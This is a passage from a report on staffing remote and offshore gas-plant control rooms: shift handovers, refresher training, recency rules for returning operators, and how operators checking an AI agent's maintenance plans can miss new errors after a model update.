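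The receiving operator then tests the link. She reads out a changing value, such as a pressure, and her colleague confirms that his screen shows the same one. This check can reveal a frozen display that otherwise looks normal. She also sends a harmless command and checks that the equipment responds. The two exchange the words that transfer control, and staff in the room giving it up keep watching until she has settled in.

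Each room should also know how to return control in normal conditions and what happens if the link fails halfway through. The plant might stop safely by itself, or the site might take over after a set number of seconds. The crews should practise returning control before they depend on it, particularly where the two rooms have slightly different controls, as at Ivar Aasen.

*MGN 703* (2024), from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, gives guidance for small uncrewed vessels that are operated from a remote centre and certified under the third edition of the Workboat Code. Only one person at a time can be the master (the person in command), and that person must be physically present at a remote centre. Masters and watchkeepers must formally hand over to their reliefs. There should be procedures for putting the vessel in a safe state if its owner cannot provide the minimum number of qualified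 people.

The British "rule" on overlapping watches comes from the same guidance, which only advises owners to consider overlapping watches so that operators can complete a comprehensive handover. It does not specify how long the overlap should be. Its training list includes transfers between control positions, between centres and to a back-up centre.

In Ocean News' *Managing Offshore Operations from an Offshore Command Center* (2022), the contractor Oceaneering says it trains underwater vehicle pilots to pass control safely between local and remote consoles and to deal with a sudden loss of communication. It also says its centres in Norway and Louisiana can quickly take over from each other. The article is promotional and gives no data on failed transfers.

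### Ten minutes or thirty

An overlap means paying two people for the same desk. The table gives the extra hours for one round-the-clock post.

| Shift pattern | Handovers a year | Cost of 10 minutes each | Cost of 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12-hour shifts a day | 730 | 122 hours | 365 hours |
| Offshore Norge's sample land rota | 1,043 | 174 hours | 521 hours |
| Three eight-hour shifts a day | 1,095 | 183 hours | 548 hours |

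With 12-hour shifts, the longer overlap adds 243 hours a year, a sixth of the 1,460 hours one offshore operator works. That is modest for a plant where a misunderstanding could kill people.

Fatigue may matter more. Two people cannot cover 24 hours and overlap unless at least one works more than 12. If they share the extra time equally, half-hour overlaps add seven hours to each person's two-week tour, while ten-minute overlaps add two hours and 20 minutes. The company can avoid the extra hours only by having a third qualified person take the desk for part of the day.

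None of the research compares ten-minute handovers with thirty-minute ones. The operators in the Durban experiment needed about five minutes to hand over one unit, but they forgot half of what they heard. Wilkinson and Lardner say handovers on 12-hour shifts typically last up to 30 minutes, and that less time may be enough if the process is simple and the handover is well organised.

A company could set a minimum of 10 minutes and allow 30 for handovers that HSE treats as high-risk. These include handovers after a long absence, from an experienced operator to an inexperienced one, during a plant upset, when maintenance continues into the next shift, and while a safety system is out of action. The sample record describes a high-risk handover because compressor B's vibration trip is off.

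Crew changes on the 2-4 rota account for 52 of the 730 handovers a year. If one handover in five were high-risk for any reason, the mixed rule would take about 170 hours a year, less than half the time needed to spend 30 minutes on every handover. The supervisor should choose the length before the shift ends, because a tired operator with a helicopter to catch has a strong incentive to choose the shorter one.

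## Keeping unused skills alive with refresher practice

A returning operator learns from a good handover what has changed, but she also needs to practise tasks she may not have done for a year. A *refresher* is any practice, test or rehearsal that slows skill decay. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reports that periodic refreshers are compulsory in aviation, nuclear power and shipping but not in some other dangerous industries. Even where the law sets a minimum, the company has to choose what kind of refresher to run and when.

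### Four ways to refresh a skill

One theory of forgetting is that people keep the skills they have learned but lose access to them. Newer skills compete with older ones, and people more easily recall whatever they have used recently. If so, an operator who has just spent a tour at a remote desk may struggle with the platform's controls for a while without having forgotten them. A refresher would make the older skill easy to recall again.

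| Refresher | What the operator does | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Full practice | Carries out the task several times with the manual to hand | Repetition turns remembered steps into actions that need little thought |
| Demonstrating the skill | Carries out the task without help, as if it were real | The effort of recalling something makes it easier to recall next time |
| Knowledge test | Recalls the steps and explains errors in a faulty procedure, without touching the controls | The same effort of recall, applied to knowledge only |
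| Symbolic rehearsal | Imagines the task or works through it on paper, for example by putting the steps in order | Mental practice exercises the sequence and the decisions |

Psychologists call the benefit of effortful recall the testing effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from people memorising words and texts, and results for complex skills are mixed.

### Experiments on a simulated water plant

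Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, and several colleagues have compared these refreshers. Participants start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They have to open valves and switch on heaters in the right order and at the right moment, and are scored mainly on how much purified gas they produce.

In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Kluge and Barbara Frank report two experiments with 68 participants each. In one, participants either practised the start-up again or demonstrated it. Both groups kept the skill, but the demonstration group had a higher mental workload. In the other, participants did either symbolic rehearsal or a knowledge test. They still knew the procedure but were moderately worse at carrying it out. An operator who can recite a start-up sequence may therefore still make mistakes when performing it. The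 comparison between hands-on and paper refreshers is indirect, because they were tested in separate experiments.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three of the refreshers. They ran three studies with 80 engineering students each and analysed the results of the 226 who had reached a minimum standard in training. The students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour and a fourth group had none. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without a manual.

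Each study used a different version of the task. One was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. The conditional version added four steps that depended on a temperature reading. In the parallel version, students carried out the 13 steps while watching another tank and adjusted the plant when that tank's level crossed a limit. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes each group made and the average litres of gas it produced in the first start-up of the third week.

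| Task | Practice | Demonstration | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 26%, 207 l | 39%, 135 l | 42%, 113 l | 53%, 83 l |
| Conditional sequence | 35%, 106 l | 60%, 160 l | 60%, 1 l | 67%, 19 l |
| Parallel sequences | 35%, 294 l | 48%, 159 l | 43%, 157 l | 64%, 44 l |

When Frank and Kluge pooled the three studies, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than demonstration. Demonstration and symbolic rehearsal led to about the same number of mistakes.

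The differences between tasks are less clear. The parallel task was the only one on which practice led to significantly more gas than demonstration, perhaps because students could learn to divide their attention only by doing it. On the conditional task, the three refreshers combined were not significantly better than no refresher in either mistakes or output, and hardly anyone in the symbolic rehearsal group produced any gas. The practice group made far fewer mistakes on that task than the demonstration group but produced less gas on average, though chance could explain the difference in output. A start-up produces purified gas only if the student gets the final steps right, so a student can do most of the sequence correctly and still produce none.

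The practice group also had an advantage because it started the plant four times in the second week, while the demonstration group had only one attempt. The studies therefore can't separate the effect of the type of refresher from the effect of the extra attempts. Frank and Kluge suggest that demonstration might be the most worthwhile choice because it takes less time, but both refreshers took about half an hour in their studies.

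### Whether a refresher holds up under stress

Operators may have to use a refreshed skill while a manager presses them to restart production. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested the effect of such pressure on 76 engineering students. About half practised the fixed sequence four times a week after training. In the third week, about half of each group did a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17, on camera and in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats. The others did similar tasks without an audience. Saliva samples confirmed that facing the judges had raised the students' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

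All the students then started the plant. On the first attempt, those who had practised produced about 128 litres more gas than those who hadn't, and stress made no clear difference to output. As a side task, students also had to remember to report a tank level three times during the start-up. Those who had practised did better at this too, but stressed students made about 0.5 fewer reports on average, whether or not they had practised. In a control room, someone else should therefore watch the rest of the plant while the operator deals with an emergency.

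By the third attempt, students who had missed the refresher produced about as much gas as those who had taken it. An operator who can rehearse just before the real task may therefore recover the skill quickly, but one who faces a sudden emergency has no chance to practice first.

The refresher made no significant difference to scores on a written test at the end, so nobody could have used the test to tell who had practised. But the students took the test after five start-ups, which had probably refreshed everyone's memory. The stress also came before the start-up, and pressure from a manager during the start-up could do more harm.

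### What research in high-risk industries adds

Klostermann, Kluge and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on complex mental skills and refreshers, published between 1972 and 2019. Thirty-six were experiments, 24 of them in laboratories. The most common settings were process industries and the military. In the experiments, people went without practice for periods ranging from less than a week to three years. The average was 17 weeks, but a few long studies probably pull it up.

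The review concludes that even a small refresher is better than none. Mental rehearsal slows skill loss but does not stop it, and practice protects some skills better than others. In one of the studies, the simplest and most familiar skill declined most even though operators had practised it, for reasons that remained unclear. In another, watching videos of good and bad performance helped people handle a new situation but did not slow skill loss.

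Klostermann and colleagues recommend hands-on practice for inexperienced operators. For experienced ones, they favour work on how the parts of the system affect each other, after checking that the operators still have the basic skills. This advice is sensible but partly inferred from research on how people first learn a skill. Their review was designed to map the research, so its tables list what improved but not by how much.

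They found no studies of refreshers for whole teams doing complex tasks, but one study of team training is mildly encouraging for rotating crews. Teams whose members changed between training and the later test had more accurate knowledge and worked together better than one might expect after a period without practice.

### From students to experienced operators

The Bochum students had trained for two hours and were tested a week after the refresher, whereas the imaginary gas-plant operator has years of experience and goes a year, on average, between manual takeovers. Frank and Kluge limit their conclusions to gaps of weeks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis, notes that earlier reviews also relied mostly on studies with short gaps.

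The experiments probably overstate how much a refresher helps an experienced operator. Before the refresher, each student had started the plant eight times, not counting two trial explorations, so four more attempts increased that experience by half. Someone who has run a plant for twenty years can't gain as much from four attempts. The students without a refresher also got much worse, with their average on the fixed sequence falling from 337 litres in training to 83 two weeks later. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because it sets each student's best training run against their first attempt after the break.

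Another large difference is that the students had to work from memory, with three or four minutes and no manual. In the life-support experiment by Sauer and colleagues, people did no worse overall after eight months, but they had a fault-finding guide and a few minutes to warm up. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but the guide and the warm-up may explain much of the difference in results. A plant restart is more like the Sauer experiment, since the crew has a written procedure and days to prepare. The Bochum results apply more strongly to an emergency shutdown, which leaves no time to look anything up.

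Experienced operators need refreshers too. Casner's airline pilots were highly experienced and still made serious navigation errors. Frank and Kluge argue that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. Since a refresher costs so little, a company can start without knowing the exact benefit, but it should not assume that the benefit of one session will last a year.

The Bochum tasks also all had a correct procedure. *Cognitive Readiness* (Kluge, 2016), a set of slides for control-room specialists, distinguishes rare tasks that follow a procedure, such as starting up a plant, from abnormal situations that are ambiguous, threaten the whole system and leave little time. Repeating one sequence prepares an operator well for a start-up, but preparing for abnormal situations requires practice at diagnosing a different fault each time. None of the Bochum experiments tested that kind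 of refresher.

### A simulator or the real plant

Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep up their manual skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and that companies should provide simulators if they could not allow this. Working on the real plant is more realistic in some ways than using a simulator. The operator experiences the actual delay between moving a valve and seeing the level change, and she learns which valve sticks. A simulator may show the plant as its designers intended it, or as it was before the last modification.

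But a simulator can safely produce the events she most needs to practise. No company would feed a false pressure reading to an operator running a live gas plant, or shut the plant down every month for practice. Manual operation mainly exercises handling, but Casner's pilots were weaker at navigation and fault-finding. The simulator is therefore better for practising diagnosis and emergency decisions, although it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

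Klostermann and colleagues found that a simulator's close physical likeness to the control room matters less for retention than whether trainees can relate the exercise to how the real task works. Expensive replicas may still help people practise under pressure. Training can also use virtual reality, which Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) report led to fewer errors and faster responses in a study of refresher training for the chemical and pharmaceutical industries.

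Planned manual operation would reduce the gas plant's output by roughly half an hour's production a year. This assumes that each of the six operators controls one part of the process by hand for half an hour in every tour, and that output falls by 2 per cent during that time. The operators work 52 tours a year between them, which makes 26 hours of manual operation.

The greater drawback is the chance that a session accidentally shuts down the plant. If one session in 500 stops the plant for 12 hours, the expected loss is 1.2 hours a year. If one in 50 does, the loss rises to 12 hours, and the plant has to restart about three times a year instead of twice. All these rates are invented, and none of the research described here measures the real ones. An extra restart adds danger as well as expense. The CSB warned after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 that many things happen at once during a restart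 and that people run many automatic systems by hand.

A company can limit the risk of manual practice by having an operator practise on one controller while the plant is steady, with a second qualified person watching. The two should agree beforehand on the limits at which they will switch back to automatic. They should not practise close to a handover or while a safety system is out of action. The operator should record the switch back in the log, because the next shift may otherwise assume that the controller is in automatic when it is still in manual.

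Operators can practise without adding danger during restarts that have to happen anyway. One chemical-plant operator, quoted by Klostermann and colleagues, thought that preserving knowledge depended on supervisors scheduling staff so that everyone does everything regularly. During a restart, the gas plant could give the controls to the operator who has gone longest without doing one and put someone who has done one recently beside her.

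Practising by hand is much safer when the automation only gives advice. An operator who reviews maintenance plans from an AI agent could write one herself each tour before looking at the agent's draft. A poor plan would waste some of her time, and comparing the two could show her what she or the agent had missed.

### A yearly plan for the gas plant

A session helps most when it interrupts a long gap. If an operator meets an event m times a year, at random, and has a refresher every T years, the average time since she last did the task in either form is (mT − 1 + e^−mT) / (m²T) years. The formula counts a refresher as equal to the real thing and spreads her work evenly over the year. For two of the tasks on the plant's list, it gives these averages:

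| Refreshers a year | Manual takeover | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 days | 12 years |
| One | 134 days | 178 days |
| Two | 78 days | 90 days |
| Four | 42 days | 45 days |

The first session of the year makes by far the largest difference. Twice a year is a reasonable starting point for simulator sessions, though no experiment described here establishes the best interval.

The plan below is for one operator on the 2-4 rota, who works 8.7 tours a year. It assumes that the platform has a small desktop version of the simulator.

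| Task and average practice gap | Refresher | When | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual takeover, 1 year | Half an hour of manual control, with a colleague watching | During every tour, between the sixth and tenth days | 4.3 |
| Plant restart, 3 years | Three run-throughs with the written procedure, taking two hours | During the tour, a day or two before the restart | 1.3 |
| Emergency shutdown, 12 years | Half a day of unclear faults on a full simulator | Twice a year, on the day before a tour of day shifts | 8 |

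The takeover practice belongs in the middle of the tour. By the sixth day, the operator has caught up with what changed while she was away and, if she is working nights, has mostly adjusted to the schedule. By the last few days, she may be too tired to experiment with a live plant. Practicing manual control trains only the handling, so the simulator sessions should also include unannounced automation failures.

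The best time to practise the restart is just before it happens. The students without a refresher caught up by their third attempt, so three run-throughs are a sensible minimum, although a real restart is longer and more complicated. A session six months earlier would help less and might teach an outdated procedure. The plant restarts twice a year and each operator is on board a third of the time, so the average is only 1.3 hours.

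The shutdown session comes before the tour because an emergency could happen on her first shift. After four weeks away she also has to work harder to recall what to do, which should help if the testing effect applies to this kind of decision. The faults should vary, and some should not call for a shutdown, or she will learn to press the button every time. An instructor could play a manager who wants to keep production running. The company should avoid holding the session before a tour of nights, since she would start her first night shift after a day of training.

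No refresher session is scheduled after a tour, because the Dutch offshore workers were sleepiest in the evenings of their first week at home, and anything the operator practised then would go unused for the rest of a four-week break. None of the Bochum experiments compared refreshers at different times, so the case for practising before a tour rests on this reasoning.

The plan takes about 14 hours a year, or just under 1 per cent of the 1,460 hours she works. In the stress experiment, students with better scores on a memory test produced more gas on their first attempt after the gap, so some operators will probably need more sessions than others, and the company can adjust the plan for each person. The eight hours in the simulator fall in her leave, so the company will have to either pay for them or reduce her hours elsewhere. It will have to agree this with the union before it draws up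 the rota.

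## Returning to supervision after a break

An operator who has kept up her refresher training may still not be ready to run the plant on her first day back. She has to recover from the journey, catch up on what has changed and get used to the controls again. If her colleague leaves on the helicopter that brought her, she may be in sole charge within an hour of landing.

### From arrival to sole responsibility

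Each step in the table deals with a different problem, so spending longer on one does not make up for skipping another.

| Step | What the returning operator does | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Sleeps after the journey and before her first shift | Tiredness |
| Review | Reads the file of changes and asks about them | Out-of-date information |
| Observation | Watches the live plant while a colleague runs it | No picture yet of what the plant is doing |
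| Supervised operation | Runs the plant with a qualified person beside her | Everyday skills that have slowed |
| Check | Diagnoses a fault or two and explains what she would do in an emergency | Rare skills that routine work doesn't test |

The review comes before the observation so that the returning operator knows what to look for. The check comes last, after she has spent a few hours at the controls, because an earlier check would partly measure slowness that soon wears off.

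Operators returning from a break can easily lose rest, especially before a night shift. An operator who wakes at home at 06:00, flies out that morning and works from 18:00 to 06:00 will have been awake for 24 hours when the shift ends. Sleeping on board from noon until 17:00 would cut that to 13. The US rules for nuclear staff (eCFR) require 10 hours off between work periods, or eight if a crew is changing schedules, and a 34-hour break in any nine days. A long journey can use up most of a ten-hour break, leaving little time for sleep.

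### What recency rules count

Nuclear power and aviation have recency rules, which set how recently people must have done or practised the job. The table gives three American examples. They come from *Conditions of licenses*, *Pilot qualification* and *Recent flight experience* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, as of July and August 2026.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots | Other pilots flying on instruments |
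|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Shifts worked | Take-offs and landings | Instrument approaches, holding patterns and tracking a course |
| Minimum | Seven of eight hours or five of 12 hours | Three of each | Six approaches, plus the other two tasks |
| Period | Each calendar quarter | The previous 90 days | The previous six calendar months |
| After a lapse | 40 hours of shift work under supervision | Three take-offs and landings with a check pilot | A proficiency check, if the lapse lasts over six months |

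Reactor operators must spend the 40 hours in the post they will fill, including a full tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. The plant must also certify that their qualifications are up to date. Operators at small research reactors need to work only four hours a quarter, or six supervised hours after a lapse.

The imaginary gas-plant operator would easily meet the nuclear minimum. On the 2-4 rota she works at least 28 twelve-hour shifts in any quarter. Even if she alternated full tours between the platform and the remote desk, she would work at least 14 in each place. The platform operators who get one working week a year in the remote room would meet the minimum in only one quarter a year.

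Counting by calendar quarter also leaves a loophole. Someone who works the first five days of January and the last five of June stays active despite a gap of more than 24 weeks. The pilots' 90-day rule does not allow this, because it covers the 90 days before each flight.

The nuclear rule may soon change. Slides from the US nuclear regulator, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), list the rules on operators' licences among those under revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible, but doesn't mention the shift minimum. The final version is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

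### Why hours at a desk do not prove practice in taking over

An operator who works only the minimum of five 12-hour shifts a quarter spends 240 hours a year at the desk. If the plant needs six manual takeovers a year, at random times, she will handle an average of 0.16 takeovers a year and has an 85 per cent chance of going the whole year without one. After a lapse, 97 per cent of returning operators would finish their 40 supervised hours without seeing a takeover.

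The shift count still keeps operators familiar with the plant, its displays and its routines. The same regulation also requires them to complete a requalification programme. A company that copied the shift count without the programme would have no evidence that its operators could take over.

The rule for airline pilots comes closer to testing the skill itself, because it counts the tasks they have performed. A pilot who has lapsed must also take off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, land from an instrument approach at the lowest limit the airline may use, and make one landing to a full stop. The check pilot can ask for further tasks before certifying the pilot as proficient.

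But a rule that counts repetitions only protects skill at the tasks it counts. Casner's 16 pilots were working for airlines, so they had presumably made their three take-offs and landings. All but one still made errors when navigating without the flight computer, which the rule doesn't require pilots to practise.

The most useful model is a minor rule for pilots who fly with night-vision goggles. To carry passengers, they must have practised changing from goggles to unaided sight and back at least three times in the previous two calendar months. For flights without passengers, the period is four months. The rule is based on how often a person has recently stopped relying on the technology, and a plant could count real or simulated manual takeovers in the same way.

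### Whether the first days of a tour are worse

Supervisors may make more mistakes just after they return, but the records are hard to interpret. Miles's count of well kicks around crew changes does not separate tired people at the end of a tour from people who have just arrived, so it cannot show which group was more likely to miss the signs of a kick.

Air traffic controllers offer a cleaner comparison because they change positions during a shift, so most of those in the study that Parke and Mishkin cite had presumably not just travelled or spent weeks without practice. If their errors did cluster in the first minutes after taking over, the most likely cause is that they had not yet built a picture of the traffic. An operator back from leave has the same problem, and perhaps others.

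Parkes found that performance stayed fairly steady over a tour of day shifts, so slow responses are probably not the main danger on a first day shift. But on a first night shift, an operator whose body clock has not adjusted could make mistakes even if they knew everything about the plant.

The offshore injury records are of little help in determining whether unfamiliarity increases injuries, because the ratio of serious to lesser injuries would not change if both rose by the same proportion.

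Workload can also make operators look more error-prone on their first day back. Suppose operators handle 300 jobs over 100 first days and make six mistakes, then handle 200 jobs over 100 days in the middle of their tours and make four. They make 50 per cent more mistakes per day on first days, but the error rate per job is 2 per cent in both cases. This could easily happen if a company saves up work for a fresh crew.

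The causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | What first-day errors should look like |
|---|---|
| Missed changes | Most involve equipment that changed during the break |
| Lost practice | They also involve unchanged equipment, and are more common after longer breaks |
| Travel and sleep loss | They increase with hours awake, and also affect people returning from a short trip |
| Workload | The excess disappears when errors are counted per job |

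The figures on kicks, controllers and injuries don't include these comparisons, so they can't separate the causes. They give a company some reason to protect the first shift, but they don't show that a refresher or an extra night's sleep would be enough.

### When the automation changed during the break

Some changes are easy to pass on. If a colleague raised an alarm limit from 60 to 70 per cent, one line in the crew-change record is enough to explain it. New software takes more explaining, because a sequence may run in a different order or a button may have moved, but the returning operator will probably notice that something has changed.

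A retrained AI model is harder to deal with because the operator may have no obvious reason to change how she checks its work. The screen and most of the answers may be the same, and the supplier may truthfully report that the new version is more accurate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, first set out this problem for people who act on an AI system's advice. They call an update compatible with a user's mental model if, wherever the user trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. Since developers seldom know what each user trusts, the researchers also propose a score that ignores the user:

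compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors.

They tested the effect on people in an online game. An AI partner called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and was right 80 per cent of the time. Players who accepted a label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead be given the correct answer, but then they earned nothing. Accepting every label also earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

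Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new ones, they did worse than players who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

A player who had learned the original errors perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. That average could fall as low as 0.2 cents if she kept her old habits and all the new version's errors fell on objects on which she had learned to trust the system. Real players adapted, and they could do so because the game showed the result after every object.

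Bansal and colleagues also retrained simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained the first version of each on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second versions performed better, but their average compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. These scores are a poor guide to updates to a mature product, because the first versions were weak.

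For an accurate system, the score can instead look too good. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. An update raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients, the group for whom she had learned to trust it. Even if all its remaining errors are new, both versions are right about the same 93 patients in every 100, so the score is 93/95, or 0.98. A supervisor therefore needs to know how many new errors there are and where they occur.

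Developers can train an updated model to make fewer errors on cases the old version got right. Models learn by minimising a loss, a number that grows as their predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, making the total L + λD. L is the ordinary loss, D is the same loss counted only where the old version was right, and λ sets how heavily new errors count. In their tests, developers could avoid some new errors with little drop in accuracy, but making the update highly compatible with the old version could reduce accuracy considerably.

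*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes improving this trade-off by tailoring updates to individual users. That would be awkward for a rotating crew of six operators who have different habits, share one desk and hand over the system's plans to each other.

More recent work mostly concerns trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how to show people what an update has changed, cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling people about an update can help restore trust after failures. But if the new version has new faults, a reassuring notice could lead an operator to check less than they should.

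*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how people who see an AI system do well on one task may expect more of it on later tasks, even quite different ones. Such expectations may well carry over between versions of a system too. Someone who was on leave when the update arrived seems more at risk of this than colleagues who saw the new version being introduced, though applying any of this work to her case is an inference.

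### A better model with a worse result

Suppose the gas plant's AI agent drafts 1,000 maintenance plans a year, 600 for pumps and 400 for compressors. The operator has learned that the agent's pump plans are nearly always right, so she glances at them and catches 10 per cent of the errors. She checks the compressor plans carefully and catches 90 per cent. During her leave, the supplier installs a new version that gets 98 per cent of plans right, up from 95 per cent. The two accuracy rates come from the hospital example, and the other figures are invented.

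| Per 1,000 plans | Old version | New version, old habits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in pump plans | 2 | 15 |
| Errors in compressor plans | 48 | 5 |
| Total errors by the agent | 50 | 20 |
| Pump errors she misses | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| Compressor errors she misses | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Total errors that reach the plant | 6.6 | 14.0 |

The agent makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but more than twice as many get past the operator. If someone told her about the change and she swapped her habits, checking pump plans carefully and glancing at the rest, 6.0 errors would get through. That would fall to 2.0 if she checked everything carefully.

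An update with 20 errors makes things worse than before only if at least six of the errors are in pump plans. If n of them are in pump plans, she misses 0.9n + 0.1(20 − n), or 0.8n + 2.

If all 15 pump errors are new and the five compressor errors are old, the compatibility score is 935/950, or 0.98. She would not learn about the new pump errors from either this score or the accuracy figure.

She would also be slow to find out from experience. About 19 plans reach her in each tour, and she would see a faulty pump plan only once every 3.5 tours on average, or about every 21 weeks. She would probably approve it, and might not learn of the mistake until the pump failed. By contrast, the players in Bansal's experiment got feedback on 75 objects in a row after the update.

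The company can find the new errors faster by running the new version on past plans whose correct answers are known, then listing the plans that it gets wrong but the old version got right. The test has to be large enough to be likely to catch an error. About 2.5 per cent of pump plans now contain one, so a test on 50 of them would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none. With 120 plans, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

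### A proposed return rule

The rule below is a proposal. Its 40-hour figure comes from the nuclear regulation, but the other limits are untested judgements. The operator answers all three questions and meets every requirement that applies.

| Question | Answer | Before she works alone |
|---|---|---|
| How long since her last shift at this desk? | Up to 10 days | Ordinary handover |
| | Over 10 days, up to five weeks | Review of changes, half an hour of observation, four hours under supervision |
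| | Over five weeks, up to 13 | The same review and observation, then a full shift under supervision |
| | Over 13 weeks | Review, a tour of the plant and 40 hours under supervision |
| Has she done or rehearsed every urgent task in the past seven months? | Yes | Nothing more |
| | No | A simulated fault for each missing task, which she has to diagnose as well as handle |
| What changed in the automation? | Limits or settings | She finds each one on the screen and explains the reason for it |
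| | Displays or sequences | She runs through each one on the simulator |
| | A retrained model or new control logic | She studies the cases it newly gets wrong and agrees which of its decisions need a full check |

Urgent tasks are those that come without warning and leave only minutes to act, such as diagnosis, takeover and emergency shutdown. Seven months leaves enough time to schedule two simulator sessions a year around a six-week rota. The question about absence refers to one desk, so an operator who has spent the past fortnight working on the platform still counts as away from the remote room.

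Under the proposal, whatever the answers, she should also sleep after travelling if she would otherwise have been awake for more than 16 hours by the end of her first shift.

An operator returning from an ordinary break on the 2-4 rota needs four supervised hours. The post has 52 returns a year, so this takes 208 hours of a second person's time, about a seventh of the hours one operator works in a year. Supervising a full shift after every return would take 624 hours. Supervising 40 hours after every return would take 2,080, more than one full-time operator works, so that much supervision makes sense only after a long absence.

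The supervising colleague could be the outgoing operator, if he takes a later flight, the shift supervisor, or someone in the land room with the same displays. The operator on the opposite shift is a poor choice because he already works 12 hours a day. If nobody is free, the company can at least postpone planned restarts and require a second approval for overrides and AI plans during those four hours.

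After a model update, one tour in which an operator finds no errors is not enough reason to relax. In the example, she receives about 12 pump plans in a tour. Even if she checks them all carefully, she has about a three in four chance of finding no errors. The six operators should pool their results. If each catches 90 per cent of errors, they need to check about 130 plans between them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which takes about 11 weeks. Testing the new version on past plans before it goes live is much quicker.

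The simulated faults will reveal only serious weaknesses. An operator who handles 70 per cent of faults correctly has a 34 per cent chance of getting three in a row right, while one who handles 95 per cent correctly has an 86 per cent chance. Good operators will sometimes fail, so a failure should lead to more practice rather than a mark on the operator's record.

None of these restrictions should limit her authority to shut the plant down. She needs that from the moment she takes the desk.

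## Checking whether the arrangement works

To find out whether its rota, handovers, refreshers and return rule work, a company should start measuring before it changes anything. Casner and colleagues could not show how much skill the airline pilots they studied had lost, because nobody had tested the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft.

### What to measure

Each outcome needs its own measure, and each measure has a blind spot.

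| Outcome | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Time to notice, diagnose and control a simulated fault, and the number of wrong actions | How she would react at four in the morning, when she isn't expecting a test |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions while the instructor pauses a scenario | Facts she could look up in seconds |
| Handover | Items in the system log that the handover record leaves out | Reasons, intentions and anything the two operators said aloud |
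| Alertness | Reaction time and lapses in a short test at the start and end of a shift | Ability to diagnose a fault |

A simulator test should record both speed and accuracy. Otherwise an operator who shuts the wrong valve in 20 seconds would score better than one who finds the right valve in 40. Timing each stage separately also helps. A returning operator who notices a fault quickly but diagnoses it slowly needs fault-finding practice, while one who diagnoses well but is clumsy with the controls may need only a few hours of practice at the control desk.

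For the paused scenario, the instructor freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness, such as which pump is running, why the crew switched to it, and what will happen to the liquid level if it trips. An operator who doesn't remember a pressure but knows exactly where to find it gets no credit, so the questions should cover what she needs to know without looking.

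The company can count omissions by comparing each handover record with the control system's log at the moment of the handover. If software later fills in the overrides and silenced alarms, the records will stop omitting them, but the incoming operator may not understand the plant any better. Asking her a few questions half an hour into the shift would show what she has taken in.

Alertness tests are most useful just before a simulator test. If an operator reacts as quickly as usual and then misdiagnoses the fault, tiredness is a less likely explanation, though still possible because a tired person can often concentrate for a few minutes.

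### Why incident counts are weak evidence

Incidents at a single plant are too rare to show whether a new rota or handover format works. Suppose the gas plant averages one serious operator error a year, and a new rota doubles that to two. If errors happen at random, the plant still has a 14 per cent chance of having none in the next year. If the new rota halves the rate instead, the chance is 61 per cent. A year without a serious error is therefore weak evidence that the rota is safe.

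The count also depends on what people report. If a company stops blaming operators for mistakes, reports may rise even as the plant gets safer. Automatic protection hides other errors. When an operator misses an alarm for a rising level and a safety trip closes the valve, the plant may record the shutdown but not the missed alarm.

Each incident is still worth investigating, since a single well-documented case can show how information got lost. But investigators can't tell from incidents whether a change to the rota has made such losses more or less common.

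### How many handovers to check

Omissions are common enough to count. Suppose a handover fails the check if its record leaves out at least one override, silenced alarm or manual controller that the log shows. The company hopes a new format will cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 5. The number of handovers it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

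Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the company needs about 430 handovers with the old format and 430 with the new one.

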